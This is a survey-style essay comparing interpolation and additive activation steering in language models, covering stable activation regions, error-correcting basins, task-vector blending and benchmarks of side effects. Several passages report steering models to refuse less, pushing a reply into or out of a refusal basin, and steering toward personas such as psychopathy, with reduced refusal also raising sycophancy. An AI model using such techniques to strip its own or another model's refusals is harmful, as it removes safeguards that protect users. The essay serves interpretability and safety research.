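Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how a model's output changes as one activation is interpolated toward another. They ran a model on two prompts and saved the activation at the last token after the first layer, A for the first prompt and B for the second. Then they reran the first prompt with A replaced by (1 − α)A + αB, for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. For each value they recorded d(α), the distance between the resulting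 activation after the last layer and the one from the first prompt's unmodified run. If the output changes evenly with α, d(α)/d(1) rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

Janiak and colleagues tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In the smallest Qwen2, the output changed almost linearly with interpolation between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. The model's preference between the two prompts' top predictions, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve. The researchers conclude that activation space contains stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that dissimilar prompts occupy different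 regions.

"Similar" is used loosely here. A pair ending in "her" and "him" counted as dissimilar, while a pair ending in "of" and "in" counted as similar. In a larger sample, the pairs with the gentlest curves ended in the same token, even when the rest of the text had nothing in common, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After one layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly its own token, so the regions at that depth may separate words more than meanings.

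Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical jump was steeper in larger models of both families. In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight, and they steepened during training. This steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger one. The jumps are therefore mostly learned. A little of the effect could come from the blending formula, since a straight blend of two equally long vectors at right angles changes direction twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

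### Plateaus and basins in later work

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, moved along an arc instead of a straight line and still found flat stretches and jumps in GPT-2 Large, though some pairs of prompts gave nearly straight curves. The plateaus were flatter and the jump sharper when more layers lay between the blend and the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when they held the feed-forward outputs constant across the blend, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Each feed-forward layer seems to move the activation slightly toward the nearer endpoint, with these small corrections adding up.

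The corrections are weaker in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) rotated early activations in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, and recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a threshold. The rotations were toward differences of means for concepts such as gender and sentiment, and toward mixtures of two such directions. Mixtures needed more rotation to pass the threshold than they would if only the size of the change mattered. This effect was consistent but small. With the typical fitted value, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs only about 5% more rotation than either direction alone. Random directions showed no such effect.

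How far an activation moves can be a very poor guide to how much the model's prediction changes. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) splits middle-layer activations in Mistral-7B into two parts using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a prediction responds to small changes. Replacing the part identified as sensitive with the same part from another prompt barely changed the prediction, while replacing the rest moved it nearly all the way to the other prompt's prediction. The test used only 25 pairs of prompts, but it suggests that sensitivity to small changes does not predict the effect of large ones.

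In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for plateaus in the middle layers, where steering usually takes place. They rotated an activation and measured how far the output of the next few layers moved per degree of rotation. Real activations lay in basins, where the output moved slowly, separated by barriers where it moved quickly. In Llama 3.1 8B, English and Chinese activations had separate basins, and rotating an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one switched the next token from English to Chinese.

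If steering works by moving activations between basins, the best additive strength should be the one that moves them to the middle of the target basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering English text toward Chinese and counting how often the most likely next token was still clearly not Chinese.

| Additive strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference of means | 17.2% | 18.7% |
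| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Strength chosen per token to reach the basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength per token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the basin helped, but most of the gain over the full difference of means came from tuning a single number.

### Why a small weight may still have an effect

Some small interpolation weights may still be useful despite these plateaus. Janiak and colleagues edited the activation after the first layer, so almost all of the model's layers could still flatten the change. When they blended after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle of the interpolation. An edit in the middle or later layers passes through fewer layers that can flatten it.

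They also edited only the last token of the prompt. Many steering methods edit every token, so attention carries altered information from several positions at once. Editing a single token can be enough to change the reply if the edit is strong. Finlayson and colleagues moved only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin, and Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to explain why the sky is blue. The later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering. Weak edits at every token can also produce refusal, so a small effect at one token is not evidence of a small effect on the reply.

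The blending experiments used activations from real prompts as endpoints, but many steering targets are averages, which may not lie in basins of their own. Finlayson and colleagues generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and found that pairs of the artificial ones generally shared a basin, with no barrier between them. They did not test class means as targets, so it is not known whether the path to a mean usually crosses a barrier.

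The nominal weight can also understate the change when a method steers several layers in a row, as Maraia and colleagues' does. Small effects accumulate over a reply too. If a weak edit gives each token an extra 1% chance of starting a polite phrase, and the chances are independent, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one such phrase.

### Equal steps in log-odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a different reason for uneven responses. The paper assumes that the log-odds of a behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is its probability, depend linearly on the activation. Adding m times a concept vector then changes the log-odds by a fixed multiple of m, whatever the input.

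The same assumption gives a simple rule for interpolation. If the original activation has log-odds L_h and the target has L_t, the blend has

L(α) = (1 − α)L_h + αL_t

Equal steps in α produce equal steps in log-odds, but not in probability. In the table, one input starts at log-odds of −4 with a target of 4, and another starts at −6 with a target of 2.

| α | Log-odds, first input | Probability | Log-odds, second input | Probability |
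|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | −2 | 11.9% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50.0% | −2 | 11.9% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 88.1% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 2 | 88.1% |

For the first input, the first quarter of the path adds 10 percentage points to the probability and the second quarter adds 38. For the second input, the first half of the path raises the probability only to 12%. When a weight seems to have no effect, the log-odds may therefore be rising steadily while the probability is still close to zero.

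The belief-dynamics experiments used additive steering. Models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether they would say statements typical of five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers in the persona. The fitted model is

log-odds = b + am + γN^q

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of earlier answers, and the other four values come from the data, with q normally below 1. Examples and steering add up, so a strength that has little effect on an empty prompt can tip the answer when the prompt already leans that way.

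The predicted and actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Many of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Predicting how many examples it takes for the persona to become the more likely answer is a harder test, but the correlations were still 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

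Steering strengths above about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others pushed the answers toward 50%, as if the model were guessing. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on phi-4-mini.

The fit also describes averages over many prompts, and an average can rise smoothly even if the response to each prompt changes abruptly. If ten prompts switch from "No" to "Yes" at ten different strengths, the share of "Yes" answers rises in steps of 10 percentage points, although no single prompt gets a graded response. The effect of steering does vary widely between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that steering can have no effect on some samples, or the opposite of the intended effect, even when it works on average.

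The S-shaped curve can't explain the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found, because they measured the activation before the model converts it into probabilities. In their dissimilar pairs, the difference between the scores of the top two predictions, which is the log-odds between those tokens, also jumped, so the log-odds were not linear in α. The two results are compatible if linearity holds only at well-chosen layers, over a limited range and on average, which were the conditions tested in the belief-dynamics experiments.

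### Blending two tasks

A task vector is an activation that represents a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that when the examples come from two tasks, the task vector lies roughly on the line between the two tasks' own vectors. Halfway activations therefore arise without steering when the prompt is ambiguous.

Xiong and colleagues then blended the vectors themselves and inserted the result into Llama-3 8B. In one experiment, the tasks were translating a number into German and into Italian. For each of several weights, they averaged each correct answer's probability over 100 new queries. Both answers received substantial probability at intermediate weights, and in most cases they were the model's two most likely outputs.

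Blending two task vectors produced a worse mixture of the tasks than giving the model mixed examples. The probabilities followed the blending weight less evenly, and more of the total probability went to irrelevant outputs, including a large share in the translation experiment. The straight line between two task vectors therefore captures only part of how the model represents a mixture.

In small transformers trained from scratch, activation and behaviour can correspond much more closely. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained models on sequences such as rolls of biased dice, where the model had to infer the bias. Activations were approximately weighted averages of the task vectors for the different biases, and the weights matched the probability of each bias given the rolls so far. A halfway activation in such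 a model represents uncertainty between two dice rather than a third die with an intermediate bias.

A halfway activation may produce intermediate probabilities, but Xiong and colleagues report that after the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task. A model halfway between German and Italian, for example, will usually write in one language or the other.

### When the text has a middle

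Text can change gradually if intermediate wordings exist. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show why in a simplified model where steering raises each token's score at its own rate. A token's probability grows as long as its rate is above the probability-weighted average for all tokens. Stronger steering raises that average, so a token with a middling rate becomes more likely and then less likely again.

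Suppose a reviewer's next word is "fine", "good" or "superb". These words start with scores of 4, 3 and 0, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

| Steering strength | "fine" | "good" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

Halfway steering makes the middle word the most likely. If "fine" and "superb" were the only options, the same steering would make them equally likely.

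Even when an intermediate behaviour exists, interpolating along a straight line may not produce it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a model from predicting numbers spread around 300 toward numbers spread around 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. When the average prediction reached 500, the spread was too large. The average would not have revealed this, since an even mixture of the two original distributions also averages 500, with a standard deviation of 224. Similarly, for image generators, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that the state between sunny and stormy is a sky with a few white clouds, not a weaker storm, and that the activations for such intermediate prompts rarely lie on the straight line between the two endpoints.

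A path can instead pass through known intermediate states. For quantities such as temperature, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) divides the range into 5 to 10 bins and interpolates between the mean activations of neighbouring bins. This method needs labelled examples of intermediate values, which are easy to collect for temperature but harder to collect for honesty.

The largest test on written replies used additive steering. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A model judge labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (no longer a coherent answer to the prompt). Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths, while others shifted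 gradually and could be steered successfully over a wide range. The position and width of the successful range varied more between concepts than between prompts.

Across all strengths tested, only 11% to 23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and on how Fan and colleagues computed the vector. Surface features such as emojis did worse than personas or topics. The three labels don't distinguish a faint trace of a concept from a strong one, so the study measures the width of the usable range but not whether the concept grows stronger within it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fits curves to the response at different steering strengths and rejects a proportional, linear fit.

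The power-seeking curve from the search for a steerable interval was uneven too. Linear-AcT's concept scores peaked near full transport. These scores count sentences that mention football at all, so a score of 50% would mean that half the sentences mention football, not that each sentence contains half as much football.

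## Fidelity and side effects compared with additive steering

Because steering can have no effect at one strength and ruin the text at another, a comparison between two rules depends heavily on the strength chosen for each. Suppose one rule makes 60% of letters polite and raises perplexity by 5%, while another makes 80% polite and raises perplexity by 20%. These figures don't show which rule is better, because the first might raise perplexity as much at a strength that made 80% of letters polite.

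A fair comparison therefore matches additive steering and interpolation on the effect they achieve rather than on their coefficients, which measure different things. Both methods should also use the same texts to find the direction or target, edit the same layer and tokens, and get the same amount of tuning. Few studies meet all these conditions. For instance, the toxicity test of AcT against ITI-C compared methods at different places in the model.

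Fidelity can be measured in the activation, as how closely the edited vector matches the intended state (such as a chosen concept score), or in the output, as how reliably the text shows the intended behaviour. A close match in the activation doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Shih and colleagues found that inserting the exact target activation at one layer hardly changed the answers.

Side effects also need separate measurements of fluency, retained ability and changes in other behaviours.

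### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva come closest to a fair comparison, though only for rules that steer along a concept direction. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they computed one direction from 256 pairs of contrasting texts and used it for every rule. Each rule edited every token at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through the model. The four datasets covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity in online comments (CivilComments) and sentiment in reviews (SST-2 and IMDB).

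The six rules differ in whether they keep the activation's length and whether every token ends with the same concept score:

| Rule | Keeps the length | Same score for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling to the original length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition, with a coefficient for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a chosen score | Yes | Yes |
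| Rotation by the same angle for every token | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a chosen score, then scaling the length | No | Yes |

The target scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For rules that leave tokens with different scores, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the setting that gave the right average. Matched addition calculates its coefficient instead. If an activation has length r and concept score γ₀, the coefficient that brings it to a score of γ is

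c = r[γ√(1 − γ₀²)/√(1 − γ²) − γ₀]

Suppose we add a multiple of a unit-length steering vector to an activation to raise their cosine similarity to 0.5. An activation of length 10 needs a coefficient of 4.7 if its similarity starts at 0.1, but 2.5 if it starts at 0.3. An activation of length 20 that starts at 0.1 needs 9.5. Ordinary addition would use the same coefficient for all three.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the models store the concepts in the direction or the length of their activations. They trained linear classifiers on whole activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on length alone. Rescaling changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in every case, while classifiers that used only length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. This was true even for Gemma, whose activation lengths have a standard deviation of about 53% of their mean at the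 steered layer, compared with 6% to 9% for the other models. The information about these concepts is therefore mainly in the activation's direction.

Matched addition and rotation to a chosen score differ only in the activation's final length, but this difference affected their side effects at high scores. There, rotation raised perplexity much more than matched addition did and usually lowered MMLU accuracy more, while the intended effect was about the same on average. At low scores, the two methods had similar side effects.

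Aparin and Gaintseva tested the effect of length alone by rotating each activation to the chosen score and then multiplying its length by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The table compares results at the original length and at 1.2 times that length. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the task gain is in percentage points.

| Concept score | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 20% longer |
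|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At a score of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer lowered perplexity about 1.8-fold, and task gains at the four lengths were within 2.5 points of each other. But perplexity was still more than 80 times normal, so neither version was usable. At 0.3, which gave most of the task gain, length made almost no difference, so length matters most when steering has already badly degraded the model's output.

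Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the concept. The geometry supports a more specific explanation, that lengthening the activation restores some of the content that rotation shrinks. Rotating an activation from a score of 0 to 0.7 shrinks the part at right angles to the concept direction to 71% of its original size. Making the result 20% longer brings this part back to 86%. Matched addition leaves it at 100% and makes the whole activation 40% longer. Shrunken content is smaller relative to the outputs that later layers add, so it has less influence. Perplexity was still falling at the longest setting tested, which also fits this account.

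The results for ordinary addition are harder to explain. Rescaling the activations to their original length after addition made little difference, even though this also changes only the length. At high scores, rotating every token's activation by the same angle raised perplexity far more than rescaled addition did, even though both keep the length. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that how the change is distributed across tokens also matters.

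The first token may partly explain the damage from rotating activations. In Llama and Qwen models, its activation can be far longer than the others, and it acts as an attention sink, a position to which other tokens give a large share of their attention. Adding a fixed vector barely changes the direction of such a long activation, but rotating every token by the same angle turns it as far as any other. If this is the cause, leaving the first token unchanged would prevent much of the damage.

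None of these rules interpolates in a straight line toward a full target state, so the study doesn't show how such a blend compares with addition. Its results suggest two risks. A straight blend usually shortens the activation, and shortening it by 10% at a score of 0.7 raised perplexity from 152 times normal to 263 times normal. A blend also changes the part of the activation at right angles to the concept direction. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned this part by about 11 degrees while keeping the score and length fixed, perplexity rose by 22% to 23% and MMLU accuracy fell by just over a point. But they turned it in directions unrelated to any target, and moving it toward a sensible target might do less harm.

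### Changes in other behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured a much wider range of side effects. Their benchmark, released in 2025 as SteeringControl, has 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety and ability. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then tested what else had changed.

One study compared affine concept editing with directional ablation and three methods that add a vector: Contrastive Activation Addition, a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), and linear artificial tomography (LAT), which steers several layers. The target for affine concept editing was the average level without the behaviour.

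Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. Entanglement, the benchmark's term for side effects, is the square root of the average squared change on the other tests. Changes of 3 and −4 points on two tests would give about 3.5 points, or 0.035. The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement. A negative value means steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

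| Goal | Model | Affine concept editing | Directional ablation | Contrastive Activation Addition | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | Gemma | 5.96 | – | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| | Llama | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| | Qwen | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Less hallucination | Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| | Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
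| | Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Less bias | Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| | Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| | Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

Affine editing had the best ratio for refusal on all three models. Across the nine combinations of model and goal, it was best in four, an additive method was best in four, and ablation was best in one. A method that changes little overall can also have a high ratio. For example, LAT's ratios above 7 for bias came with small improvements.

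The large gap on refusal isn't a fair test of the rules. Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1 and tried only whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. Addition could therefore move an activation by at most 3 units at each layer, however long the activation was, while affine editing and ablation moved it as far as necessary. Coefficients of magnitude 3 were among the most often chosen, which suggests a wider range might have helped. Contrastive Activation Addition also took its direction from multiple-choice questions and edited only the tokens after the instruction, while affine editing used ordinary prompts and edited every token.

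Steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2% on average, whatever the goal, but changes in social behaviour and moral or political judgement exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other models. The worst decline in a social behaviour was 76%. Reducing refusal often made models more sycophantic and worse at judging right from wrong. Reducing hallucination shifted political views to the left on Gemma and to the right on Llama. A comparison based only on perplexity and MMLU would miss most of these side effects.

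Methods that steer by adding a vector can also differ in their side effects. Siu and colleagues used two such methods to make Llama invent fewer facts. PCA also made it contradict the supplied text less often, while Contrastive Activation Addition made it do so more often. The difference must come from the vector or from where and how strongly the researchers applied it.

Safeguards on when and how strongly to steer also made a large difference. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Removing this filter made steering more effective at reducing refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled the side effects. Steering only on prompts similar to those used to calibrate the method undid most of this increase for refusal. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions,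 so the method steered too often.

### Affine rules and Activation Transport

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, developed an affine rule for switching one concept to another, such as toxicity to helpfulness. For one pair of concepts, it simplifies to

h' = h + βk(h)v

Here v is a fixed vector that points from the old concept to the new one, β is the strength, and k(h) estimates how strongly the activation h shows the old concept compared with an average activation. The rule therefore adds v with a coefficient that depends on the input. It also interpolates from h toward h + k(h)v with weight β, although the main tests used weights of 3 and 5, which go past that target.

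The baseline was h − β⟨s, h⟩s, where s is the concept direction. The amount subtracted also depends on the input, but the concept is measured from zero instead of from the average. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Gaintseva and colleagues measured toxicity and checked whether the model could still write about four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics. A model judge scored this writing from 0 to 10.

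| Method | Toxicity, β = 3 | Unrelated concepts, β = 3 | Toxicity, β = 5 | Unrelated concepts, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.369 | 8.45 | 0.380 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.344 | 8.47 | 0.346 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.309 | 8.50 | 0.281 | 8.48 |

Without steering, toxicity was 0.371 and the score for unrelated concepts was 8.46. The baseline collapsed at β = 5 partly because the steering was so strong that it reversed the component along s and made it four times as large. But the baseline also failed to reduce toxicity at β = 3, where it did little damage. LEACE-Switch reverses the concept relative to the average activation and allows for correlations between coordinates. It preserved unrelated concepts as well as MidSteer did, so MidSteer's lower toxicity is probably due to its use of a separate target concept.

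A separate target had another advantage when Gaintseva and colleagues steered an image generator to replace horses with motorcycles. The baseline and LEACE-Switch also turned requested motorcycles into horses, because they swap the two concepts. MidSteer left requested motorcycles almost unchanged. The experiments did not test adding a fixed vector, so they support measuring each activation carefully but don't show that interpolation beats ordinary addition.

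Kunda, Kurz and colleagues compared AcT directly with additive steering in *First-Order Steering* (October 2026). They steered three models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language, alone or in combination. They edited the same layer with every method and used classifiers to check the output. Averaged over the three behaviours and three models, Linear-AcT succeeded 30.3% of the time and Contrastive Activation Addition 27.4%.

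This small average advantage hides large differences in both directions. On Mistral-7B, Linear-AcT produced archaic language more often (51.4% against 35.5%) but bullet points less often (50.8% against 58.7%). Of the nine combinations of model and behaviour, each method was clearly ahead in two, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in the other five. Kunda and colleagues took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, so the steering strengths were not matched, and they did not measure fluency or retained ability. Editing a single layer may also have disadvantaged Linear-AcT, since its developers got their best results by steering many layers.

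The best method in the study, which scored 46.4%, adds fixed vectors. Kunda and colleagues first fine-tune a small set of extra weights for each behaviour. They then calculate how the activation begins to change as those weights are switched on, and average this change over many prompts to get the steering vector. The method beat its best competitor by 39.3 points on Qwen, 3.3 on Mistral and 0.7 on Gemma. At least on Qwen, finding a better vector helped far more than replacing addition with a transport map.

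### Strength of the evidence for each rule

No published test appears to use the same two sets of texts to compare interpolating toward one set's mean activation with adding the difference between the two means, at equal effect. The experiment by Shih and colleagues is the closest, but it replaced one token's activation completely and used a different target for each prompt. The next table compares the main rules, and its last column shows how strong the evidence is that each one improves on ordinary addition.

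| Rule | What it preserves | Can it overshoot? | Typical failure | Evidence of an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | Differences between activations | Yes | Too strong for some tokens, too weak for others | Baseline |
| Add a vector scaled for each activation | Everything outside the steering direction | Not if it aims for a set level | Makes activations too long at high strengths | Moderate, but often against poorly tuned baselines |
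| Interpolate toward a fixed target | The pattern of differences, at a smaller size | No | Loses content | Very weak |
| Interpolate toward a predicted target | Whatever the prediction retains | Not past the prediction | Depends on accurate predictions | Large gains on syllogisms, but no direct comparison |
| Linear-AcT | The order of values in each coordinate | Yes, especially for extreme values | Loses ability on some models | Moderate for ease of tuning, weak for text quality |
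| Set the concept coordinate | Everything at right angles to the concept | No | Weakens activations already past the target | Mixed |
| Rotate toward a concept direction | Length | Not past the chosen angle | Shrinks other content | Mixed |

### Whether adding or interpolating matters

The main argument for interpolation is that its strength has a natural limit at α = 1, even without tuning. Supporters of additive steering can reply that a short search on validation data usually finds a workable coefficient, and that the limit's usefulness depends on the quality of the target representation.

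The best argument for additive steering is that it preserves the differences between inputs. However, the same shift affects some tokens more than others, so some get too much steering and others too little.

This leads to a third view, that choosing the right strength for each input matters more than whether the rule adds or interpolates. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, the ICML 2026 version of Aparin and Gaintseva's study, similarly describes steering as a control problem over individual tokens instead of a choice of one additive strength. MidSteer and In-Distribution Steering also do well by adapting the strength of an added vector.

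Limiting ordinary addition also seems to help. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds a vector, then restores the activation's original length and keeps its coordinate along the vector within a set range. Applying these two corrections together consistently improved results for toxicity, fear and sadness. The experiment didn't separate their effects, but rescaling did little in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests of ordinary addition, so the limit on the coordinate may account for most of the improvement.

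*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) argues that effective steering requires curved paths that vary between tokens. It bases this on a network that learned such paths when trained to steer in several steps. This result shows that these paths can work, but not that they are necessary.

Adapting the steering strength isn't always enough to avoid damage. Rotation to a chosen score adapts the strength to every token but still damages the model badly at high scores. In Cheng and colleagues' backtracking method, written answers were slightly better when every correction had the same strength.

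For edits along one direction, the choice between adding and interpolating is partly a matter of notation. Setting the concept coordinate and matched addition both add a multiple of the concept direction that varies by activation. The multiple is chosen to give a set coordinate in the first method and a set angle in the second. In these cases, the important decisions are which direction to use and how far to move each activation along it.

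Interpolation and additive steering differ more when the target is a full state, because interpolation then also moves the activation in directions that the steering vector doesn't cover. Adding a fixed vector can't reproduce that movement with any coefficient. The extra movement could help if the target supplies useful information about the particular input, which a predicted target might do but a fixed one can't.
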